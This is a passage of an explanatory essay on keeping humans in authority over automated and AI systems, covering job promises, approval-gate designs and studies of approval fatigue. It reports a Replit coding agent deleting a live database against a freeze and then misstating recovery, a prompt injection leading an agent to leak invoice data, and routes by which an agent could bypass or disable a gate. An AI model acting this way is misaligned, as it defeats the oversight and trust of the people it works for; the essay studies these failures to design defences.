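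The weaver kept authority because the loom was allowed to run only within limits. It could weave and replace an empty shuttle on its own, but when a thread broke, it stopped until a person had dealt with the fault. A loom is an easy case because breaks are simple to detect mechanically and stopping only reduces production. The benefits software has no comparable signal that a recipient is in hospital.

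The loom's owners could also choose how to use the time it saved. In *Why we should design human-centered companies in the age of AI* (Ignace, Meneses and Panayotov, 2026), Panayotov writes that they could either use fewer weavers for the same work or have the same weavers do better work. He says Toyota's later production system made the second choice routine by directing people's freed time to solving problems. Panayotov co-founded an AI company and writes for a magazine that promotes Toyota's methods, so he is not neutral.

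A better-documented example of the second choice is New United Motor Manufacturing, a car plant that Toyota and General Motors opened together in Fremont, California, in 1984. Its agreement with the United Auto Workers union ruled out layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's long-term survival, and managers first had to take other measures, such as cutting their own pay. Workers who saw a defect could pull a cord, which called a team leader and stopped the line if the two could not fix the problem in time. Paul Adler, a management researcher who studied the plant, wrote in 1993 that it had kept its workers through a slump in the late 1980s and given them training and improvement projects. The cord gave workers the right to stop a process already under way, not to decide whether it started. The job promise also had limits. The plant closed in 2010, the year after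 General Motors withdrew.

### Fewer staff, and nobody to decide

Michigan's unemployment agency cut its staff and also gave a computer system the authority to decide fraud cases. It laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, about a year before it introduced the $47 million system, called MiDAS, in 2013, as Bridge Magazine reports. The agency introduced the system partly to save the cost of those jobs. MiDAS searched benefit claims for fraud, including some that were years old, and issued findings by itself. Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. The agency typically demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from people's pay and tax refunds.

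Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in the first quarter of 2014 before he was laid off in February, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. MiDAS wrongly spread his earnings over all 13 weeks of the quarter, so he appeared to have earned about $724 a week while he was claiming benefits. His lawyers argued that anyone who looked at his file could have spotted the mistake. Grifka took his pay records to the agency's office three times and spoke to three employees, but none of them corrected it. So even the staff who remained had little power over the finding, at least in his experience.

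The agency later reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone and found that 93 percent were wrong. Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency was also reviewing 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and had reversed about 44 percent of those it had examined. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to staff involvement. Even so, a 44 percent reversal rate is terrible, and suggests that the employees involved were often unable or unwilling to question the computer.

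Trained employees have had to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Carr writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The true number was probably lower, because the agency gave that same figure for everyone whose case it was reviewing, and it did not reverse every case.

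### Counting staff and counting refusals

An auditor can test a promise not to replace people by counting the people in each role before and after the employer introduces an automated system. The count should include contractors and track hours and pay, because otherwise the employer could meet the promise by moving the work abroad. If the employer promised that existing workers would keep their jobs, the auditor should also follow those workers over time.

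To test authority, the auditor must find out who may refuse an action, whether a refusal stops it, and how often people refuse. A low refusal rate proves little until someone has measured how many proposals are wrong, since the software may be making good ones. If an audit of the benefits office found that 5 percent of the 2,000 daily flags were mistaken, the caseworkers should be refusing about 100 a day. If they refuse four, they are missing at least 96 of the mistakes. In Michigan, reviewers who had read the computer's cases would have had to reject more than nine out of ten.

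Outsiders can rarely make this comparison. Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared, but the published figures do not include how often a doctor refused to sign a denial. Patients also may not know whether an algorithm handled their claim, while laid-off workers at least know that their jobs are gone. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim, and that patients find it hard to prove otherwise. Drozd dismissed three of the six patients from the California case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims.

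### Where the two promises meet

Although neither promise implies the other, breaking one can make the other harder to keep. If the benefits agency cut its ten caseworkers to two and still sent them 2,000 flags a day, they would have less than 29 seconds for each one. They would still have the right to refuse but too little time to use it, and colleagues who knew how to recognise an unusual case would have left. The Pentagon took a similar risk when it cut the team that assessed civilian harm for Central Command from ten people to one.

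Job security can support authority more directly. Caseworkers who expect to lose their jobs for slowing the software down may approve a suspension they think is wrong. Panayotov adds that if employers turn every hour saved into a staff cut, people will "rationally resist and hide what they know". He also describes employees who oversee a machine's output and must answer for it but have no authority over it, which makes them likely moral crumple zones.

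Trade unions and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, therefore pursue both aims. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, called for a "human-in-command" approach in which people always control machines. An ILO commission adopted the phrase in its 2019 report *Work for a Brighter Future*. It wanted people to make the final decisions affecting work, and workers and managers to negotiate how work is designed. This is narrower than the principle of prior authority because it protects employees from a computer that sets their shifts or, where the law allows, dismisses them, but not necessarily a tenant from a computer that stops a benefit payment.

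Negotiators who want both promises usually write them down separately. The 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation between European employers and unions covers securing employment in one chapter and keeping humans in control of AI in another. In the 2023 contract between American screenwriters and the Hollywood studios, one clause set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, and another barred studios from requiring a writer to use AI software. Without the first clause, a studio could have respected every writer's right to refuse AI while hiring far fewer writers. US East Coast dockworkers instead negotiated a ban on fully automated port equipment, which they defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The ban keeps a person operating the crane, but does not by itself determine who may refuse to move a container.

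Promises about jobs also matter for reasons unrelated to control. People depend on their jobs for income and often for health insurance or a place in their community. A dismissed weaver can lose all of these even if a former colleague still decides when the looms restart. A town can also suffer when a large employer cuts its staff. Radavoi (2025), in *Preserving human relevance, as a new social responsibility of business*, counts job loss and loss of human control as distinct harms of AI, and argues that companies have a social duty to keep people relevant.

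There are also good arguments against promising to keep every job. Watching threads all day was dull work, and the money a mill saved by automating it could pay for higher wages or cheaper cloth. But the people who gain from such savings are often not the ones who lose their jobs, so it is fair to ask employers for notice, retraining or compensation. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas won contracts that still allow casinos to automate jobs but require them to pay workers who lose their jobs to new technology $2,000 for each year they have worked.

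## How prior authority is built into a system

A rule that a person must approve an action has little effect on software that can act without that person's approval. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent to alter nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

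The freeze existed only as words in a conversation. The agent had working credentials for the live database, and no other software checked whether Lemkin had agreed to a deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. He said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from the copies used in development, and add a mode for planning without changing any code. This separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

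Designers can protect other actions in a similar way. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stopped a tenant's support for October and owes her £860. An AI agent finds the mistake, calculates the sum and prepares the payment. A team leader has the right to approve or refuse it.

### Sorting actions and holding them at the gate

Designers start by deciding which actions need a person's approval. Reading the tenant's file changes nothing, and a caseworker can delete a bad draft letter, but the agency may never recover money sent to the wrong account. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. It then applies rules in a fixed order. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. An action nobody foresaw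 therefore waits for a decision instead of running by default.

An agent may be wrong about which actions it can undo. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that gets this information from the site where the action will happen, since a bank knows better than an agent whether it can recall a transfer. The design separately checks the permissions delegated to the agent and the rules its owner has written, and resolves any conflict cautiously.

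*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that sorting actions one at a time can miss a risk that depends on their order or number. If the agency let its agent make payments of up to £1,000 each without approval, ten payments of £900 to the same account would all pass, so the agency would also need a limit on the total.

The software that proposes a payment should not be able to make it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system sold by their company, ChainIT. Its agent may gather evidence and propose a payment but never holds unrestricted account credentials or the final authority to pay. Goujon divides the work further. One layer of software proposes an act, another decides, a third issues the authorisation, a checkpoint verifies it, and the target system carries out the act. At the benefits agency, the agent would write the proposal and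 the team leader would decide. The gate would be the payment connector, a small program connected to the bank, and only it would hold the credentials.

When the proposal arrives, the agency's rules must produce one of several answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), these are "Allow", "Deny" and "Approve". Despite its name, "Approve" suspends the action until someone approves it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that makes such gates, calls this answer "defer". In Fatmi's design, the connector accepts only a signed permit for the exact action, so the agent can't bypass the gate by contacting the connector directly. LERA's governance gate would sit at the same point.

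### Showing the payment and binding the approval to it

The team leader has to see what she is approving, on a screen that the agent does not control. Otherwise the agent could display £860 and submit £8,600. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent in a transaction as a potential attacker. It therefore requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, to show the details and get the user's consent.

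The screen should also show side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but an automatic database rule also creates a notification nobody approved. Paying the tenant's arrears might similarly close her case and end her appeal. In the paper's system, EffectMatch, the approving person or application specifies the complete expected result in advance. The software makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with the approved result, and cancels all of it if anything differs.

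Next, the system binds the approval to the payment, usually with a hash function. This is a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short string, which works as a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the record produces a different fingerprint, and finding two records with the same one is infeasible in practice. For the tenant's payment, the calculation would be

*h* = H(payer, payee, account, amount, currency, purpose, expiry, one-time number)

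The software must first write the fields in a standard form, so that £860 and £860.00 give the same fingerprint. Fatmi shows three versions of one email request, with the fields in different orders and trivial additions, that produce the same fingerprint. The team leader's device signs the fingerprint, *h*. When the payment reaches the connector, it recalculates the fingerprint from the details it is about to send to the bank. It pays only if the two fingerprints match, the signature is hers, and the approval has not expired, been used or been withdrawn.

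Now suppose the amount changes after she has signed.

| Field | What the team leader approved | What reaches the connector |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The tenant, account ending 4417 | The tenant, account ending 4417 |
| Amount | £860.00 | £8,600.00 |
| Purpose | October arrears, case 2207 | October arrears, case 2207 |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | 5 p.m. today |
| Approver | Team leader | Team leader |
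| Result | Signed fingerprint | Different fingerprint, so no payment |

The connector refuses the payment whether the amount changed because of a thief, a misplaced decimal point or a legitimate recalculation. Even if the agency really owes the tenant £8,600 because the mistake goes back ten months, the team leader judged only whether to pay £860, and she might have asked for more evidence before approving ten times as much. Without binding, her approval would permit payment of whatever sum the software later supplied. The agent can submit a new proposal, and her screen will show £8,600.

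Even before AI agents, a payment could differ from what a person had approved. Blackburn and colleagues mention wire transfers to an account that changed after someone had approved the invoice, and payment files that did not match what two managers had seen on their screens. Payment systems have a partial remedy called dynamic linking, which AP2's *Glossary* describes as tying a customer's authentication to details such as the amount and payee.

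Binding protects some fields better than others. The connector can check that the amount is £860, that the money is going to the approved account, and that the purpose still reads "October arrears". The team leader has to judge from the file whether the agency owes any arrears, because the connector can't check that.

### Expiry, changed facts and single use

The approval expires at 5 p.m. because the facts behind it may change. After that time, the connector rejects the payment even if every field matches. But the facts can also change sooner. If another office pays the tenant by hand at 3 p.m., the approval will still be valid when the agent pays at 4 p.m., and the tenant will be paid twice.

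A gate therefore has to check the circumstances again just before it acts. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is authorised under version 41 of the agent's authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version rises to 42, although nobody has edited any policy. The gate rejects the order because its authorisation still carries the old number. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that sends every approved action back through all the checks, since the agent's permissions may have changed while the action was on hold.

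If any change to the tenant's record cancelled the approval, even a new telephone number would needlessly send the payment back to the team leader. Shajari's version number changes only when a reassessment alters what the agent may do. Someone still has to specify which facts matter to which actions, and a fact left off the list won't trigger a reassessment.

Each approval should also work only once. Suppose the bank accepts the £860 but its reply gets lost. An agent that receives no confirmation may try again, and the tenant would receive £1,720. *HGC* (2026) separates approving an action from sending it. Approval creates a right to send one specific request, which the system uses up just before sending. EffectMatch likewise marks an approval as used before anything irreversible happens, so a crash cannot make it valid again. But if the system crashes just before sending, the approval is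 still used up. Someone then has to find out whether the bank paid, and may have to approve the payment again.

### Keeping a record, and staying blocked

The system should record who approved what, and on what evidence. Fatmi's records contain the action's fingerprint, the version of the policy, a fingerprint of the system's state, the decision and the time. Each record includes a value calculated from the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. For the tenant's payment, the agency should also keep the version of the case file that the team leader saw. If the file turns out to have been wrong, an auditor can then tell whether she overlooked something or never had the information.

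The record must also distinguish the person from the software. Agents often log in as their users, so a bank or website can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that received it. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), a design for AI systems that work with maps and other geographic data, puts human decisions in the same record as the software's actions, so that no approval exists only in someone's email.

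*Right to History* treats a missed deadline as a refusal. For example, if a team leader has until 5 p.m. to answer a payment request and doesn't, the payment does not go out. The gate must also refuse the action if it breaks down, which engineers call failing closed. Fatmi tested a prototype with timeouts and an emergency stop, and it denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials.

### Signed mandates and delegated authority

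The team leader approved one payment, but people often want an agent to act while they are away. They then need to give it limited authority that other companies can verify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed mandates. The current version has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Either can be closed, which covers one final order, or open, which lets the agent choose an order within set limits.

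AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy limited-edition trainers. The user signs open mandates that allow the agent to buy one pair in a specified size, from one shop, for no more than $200, within an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs the final order with its own key. The shop checks that the goods fit the user's limits, while the company that supplies the payment details checks the amount and the payee. The payment would fail at $201, but it would go through if the price rose from $150 to $199 during the hour, because the user approved a maximum, not a specific price. If the shop isn't sure the order fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

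A payment mandate can also allow repeated purchases, such as one a month for up to 12 months, with a cap on the total. Someone then has to track the purchases against those limits. AP2 instructs shopping agents not to present another open mandate until they receive a rejection of the previous one, so that an agent cannot use one permission for several orders. Unless a payment company also tracks the agent's spending, this rule works only if the agent complies, as was the case with Lemkin's freeze.

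AP2 also lets one company play every role in a transaction, and in one arrangement the agent's provider signs in place of the user. The shop then has only the provider's word that the user saw the limits and agreed to them. The shop still has mandates to check, because UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping, requires a purchase to fail if the request arrives without them. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in, announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent.

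Researchers have proposed similar credentials for tasks other than shopping. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets a calendar application read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password. The design has three tokens, which are signed pieces of data. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects the two. The user signs the delegation token and can specify in it what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

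South and colleagues accept that people prefer to give instructions in ordinary language, but consider them too imprecise to be the only control. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker may slip in instructions that the agent then follows. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had meant to give.

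South and colleagues propose translating a user's written instructions into rules that ordinary software can enforce. A user might write that the agent may read and change files about Project Alpha but may not open any financial folders. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves. The computer then enforces the list regardless of how the agent interprets it. This works better for files and accounts, which software can list, than for open-ended tasks such as "handle my correspondence". The translation may also contain mistakes, and South and colleagues leave measuring their frequency to later work.

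In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an agent's mandate lists the organisations it may deal with, the actions it may take, those that need fresh human approval, whether it may pass its authority to another agent, and an expiry date. Every signed action carries a marker showing whether the agent was acting within its mandate or a person approved that specific action. An auditor at the benefits agency could therefore tell whether a person had approved the tenant's £860 payment, or whether it only fell within limits that the director had set months before.

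### Three grades of permission

Several designs from 2026 combine standing authority and individual approval in one set of rules. Papantoniou and Hilton's system gives each proposed operation one of three grades based on its risk and consequences, the applicable policy, and the strength and certainty of the evidence. The table applies these grades to the benefits agency.

| Grade | Example | What the gate requires |
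|---|---|---|
| Permit | Reading a case file or drafting a letter | A record of the action |
| Permit with conditions | Paying arrears of up to £100 to an account the tenant has used for six months | Proof that the conditions hold and that the day's total is under £2,000 |
| Human authorisation required | Paying £860, or paying any amount into a new account | A signed approval of that exact payment |

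The middle grade is a form of standing authority. The ChainIT system described by Blackburn and colleagues works similarly. An agent can pay alone within its limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee, a changed account, a higher value or an irreversible payment method. Blackburn and colleagues also keep the risk grade separate from the decision whether to pay, because a high-risk payment may be proper and the agency should refuse even a £5 payment to someone it does not owe.

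A grade can also change while the agent is working. Shajari considers a trading agent that its owner has tested only in calm markets. If prices become volatile, the system can reduce the agent's limits, require a person to approve every trade, or allow it only to make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never beyond a ceiling set by its owner.

The agent must not be able to move its own payments from the bottom row of the table to the top. Papantoniou and Hilton therefore do not let the part of their system that learns from experience change the system's policies or permissions. It can only propose changes for an authorised person to approve.

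Most of these designs have had little testing. Papantoniou and Hilton checked theirs for consistency and walked through an invented case, but have not measured its performance. Goujon's model is conceptual. Shajari ran tests only in trading, with a simulated broker. The designs show that graded authority is technically possible, but give almost no evidence about how often real organisations would put an action in the wrong grade.

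### Delay and stalled work

Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people, and the gate itself adds almost none. Fatmi's prototype, running on one workstation, took about 2 milliseconds to reach a typical decision and under 10 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. A 12-minute review by a caseworker takes more than 300,000 times as long as a typical decision by the gate.

Ten caseworkers who spend 12 minutes on each case can review 400 of the day's 2,000 flags. The other 1,600 wait, and at that rate the queue holds 8,000 after five days. The agency bears the cost when a suspension is delayed, but if payment of the tenant's arrears is delayed, she may miss her rent.

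The agency can reduce this harm without letting payments go out unapproved. It can name a deputy for when the team leader is away, put urgent payments first in the queue, give standing authority for small arrears where cases hardly differ, or hire more staff. A timer that releases the £860 whenever nobody answers would be quicker, but it would again be default-execute.

Too many requests can also cause harm, because people may start approving them without reading. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes how hard it is to choose how finely to sort actions. Coarse categories make the gate stop many safe actions, while fine ones need constant upkeep, and a mistake in them may let a dangerous action through.

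### Routes around the gate

A control can stop only the actions that pass through it. Even if the connector checks every payment sent through it correctly, an agent can bypass it by finding a manager's banking password in a shared folder, or by adding a line to the file of payments that another program sends to the bank each night. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed this way in 2012 because nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders.

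Fatmi's figures show how hard it is to be sure that a gate stops every unauthorised action. Fatmi calls the gate "non-bypassable", and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But Fatmi also reports that 99.93 percent of attempted actions in an ordinary run were covered, which by the paper's own formula means that about 7 in 10,000 went ahead without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. That may well be right, but at the same rate one or two of the benefits agency's 2,000 daily suspensions would get past the gate. The test also covered only tools that Fatmi had set up to demand a permit, whereas a real organisation has older programs that don't check for permits.

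EffectMatch deals with this problem more directly. Before it runs an operation, it lists the ways in which the agent's account could change data or send something out. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it does not start if it finds one it can't classify. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 206 publicly available business tasks, and it let every correct operation finish and stopped every faulty one they tested. This is the strongest experimental result among these designs, although the researchers chose the faults themselves and the database version works only in a restricted setup registered in advance. EffectMatch also can't cancel a payment that has already reached a bank and can only stop the agent from continuing as if all had gone well.

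An agent with administrator rights might get past any of these gates by changing the rules, issuing itself a new permit or switching the gate off. The people who run the gate therefore need accounts that the agent cannot use, and changes to the gate need approval like any other consequential action. Before relying on the system, the agency can test this by giving a tester the same access and tools as the agent and asking them to try to move £1 without the team leader's approval.

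## What happens when people are asked to approve

Even when a system must hold the tenant's £860 until the team leader signs, she can sign without opening the file. In studies of how pilots, programmers and members of the public respond to requests for approval, many participants approved things they had good reason to refuse. Part of the explanation is approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many requests, and part is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

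### Pilots and controllers

Billings tentatively recommended management by consent for airliners in 1991, without an experiment to support it. Olson and Sarter (2001) reported an experiment on it in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic control sends to an aircraft. Each scenario contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or correct what the automation proposed. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so consented to actions they should have stopped.

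Some conflicts lay in the clearance and others in how the automation carried it out. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives an example of the first kind, a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In the second kind, called an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the job in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

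Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, traces this to how pilots monitor a highly automated cockpit. Instead of scanning all their instruments, they check the few indications that should change if the automation is doing what they asked. They therefore notice when it fails to do something, but not when it does something extra. When a pilot selects a different runway, for example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot sees the new runway on the display and has no reason to look for a deletion. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still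 missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts.

A survey of 206 airline pilots still found a strong preference for management by consent, in which automation asks before acting. The most common reason was control. The pilots leaned towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was heavy or the task was not critical. They would therefore have given up consent under time pressure, when it works worst. Their general preference was reasonable, though, because a right to refuse is useful when a pilot does notice something wrong.

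Management by exception has a different weakness. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the proposed rules for Free Flight, under which controllers would step in only when necessary. The group worked through an invented incident on a mock radar display. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after it reported starting a climb, while rush-hour traffic approached.

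If the controllers stepped in early, they would have to take charge of many aircraft without knowing which were in danger. One of them predicted "a mad scramble". If they waited for better evidence, they would have little time left to act on it. The controllers could not agree on when to step in, how many aircraft to control or how tightly, and one finally asked whether they had to do anything. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm would not remove the dilemma, because whoever sets its threshold faces the same choice between intervening too early and too late. They prefer automation that continuously shows how much effort it needs to keep things on target. The study illustrates how a veto can fail, but it was a small exploratory exercise without a time limit and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

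### One dangerous command among many

Many of today's approvers are programmers who work with AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

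Of 1,053 testers, only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode, an automated reviewer that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue may explain some or all of the drop, but it doesn't explain why about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the beginning.

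Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to announce auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A programmer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. But programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the software. At the testers' rate, the ten caseworkers in the benefits office would catch about 14 of 100 mistaken suspensions, though nobody has shown that the rate applies to case files.

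People did much better in an online game in which they approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. But the game warned players about threats, and about 34 percent of the commands they saw were threats. Anthropic's testers had no warning and met one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to ordinary work. The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45 percent of the time, and only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than 20 percent of the safe commands.

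### Why people say yes

Tired users may stop reading approval requests or arrange not to receive them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has clicked yes 40 times may trust the command or may just be tired, and a program that turned this habit into a standing permission could not distinguish the two.

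Many requests also leave out what the person needs to know. In 31 of the file reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The threat that players of the online game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, this script sent data to an outside server. A log just above the request showed players the script's contents, but they approved the command 64.7 percent of the time.

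Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied cases in which an action is dangerous because of the steps before it. In their main example, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look normal, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

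The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
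| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen showed in one place that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor, but it added no new facts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The study was small and the volunteers were unpaid. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with the simplest screen.

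The effort required to correct an error also affects what people approve. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. This second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the first group, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model.

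Requiring extra work for one answer therefore pushes people towards the other. If caseworkers must write a paragraph to refuse a suspension but can approve it with one click, they will probably approve more mistaken suspensions. An agency that worries more about wrongful suspensions than about delayed ones could require the paragraph for approval instead. Beck and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and caseworkers might paste in the same paragraph each time.

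A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This differs from Olson's finding about pilots who distrusted their automation, so choosing sceptical approvers may help with some tasks and not others. Participants caught about 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

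### Asking about the plan or the kind of action

People may judge better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests for single permissions. A programmer can usually tell whether a plan to restructure a database makes sense, but may have no opinion on one obscure command. But the difference in rejection rates doesn't prove that people examine plans more carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that they want a different approach.

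*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about the plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan, then asks again when it submits the finished code. The second request matters because a plan can go wrong after someone approves it. In the invoice example, a plan to check the invoices and send the totals would have looked sensible.

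Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected if they set rules in advance for kinds of action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

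One group of participants decided on every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40 percent. Participants helped by the model blocked 54 percent, and those who decided on everything blocked 60 percent. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. When asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. The number of requests can't explain the difference,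 because the rule-setters received about 11 each and the other group 18. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

Only the difference between the rule-setters and the group that decided on everything was statistically reliable. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group alone, so the assignment was not fully random. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person who says yes to $12 of travel insurance may want it, and is entitled to extend the assistant's task. That explanation is less convincing for the private messages, which 17 of the 23 rule-setters who were asked let the assistant read.

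### Letting software approve

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to these problems by using a second AI system as a reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read files and edit those in its project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can check and reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver".

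The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second more carefully examines whatever the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns the decision to the user.

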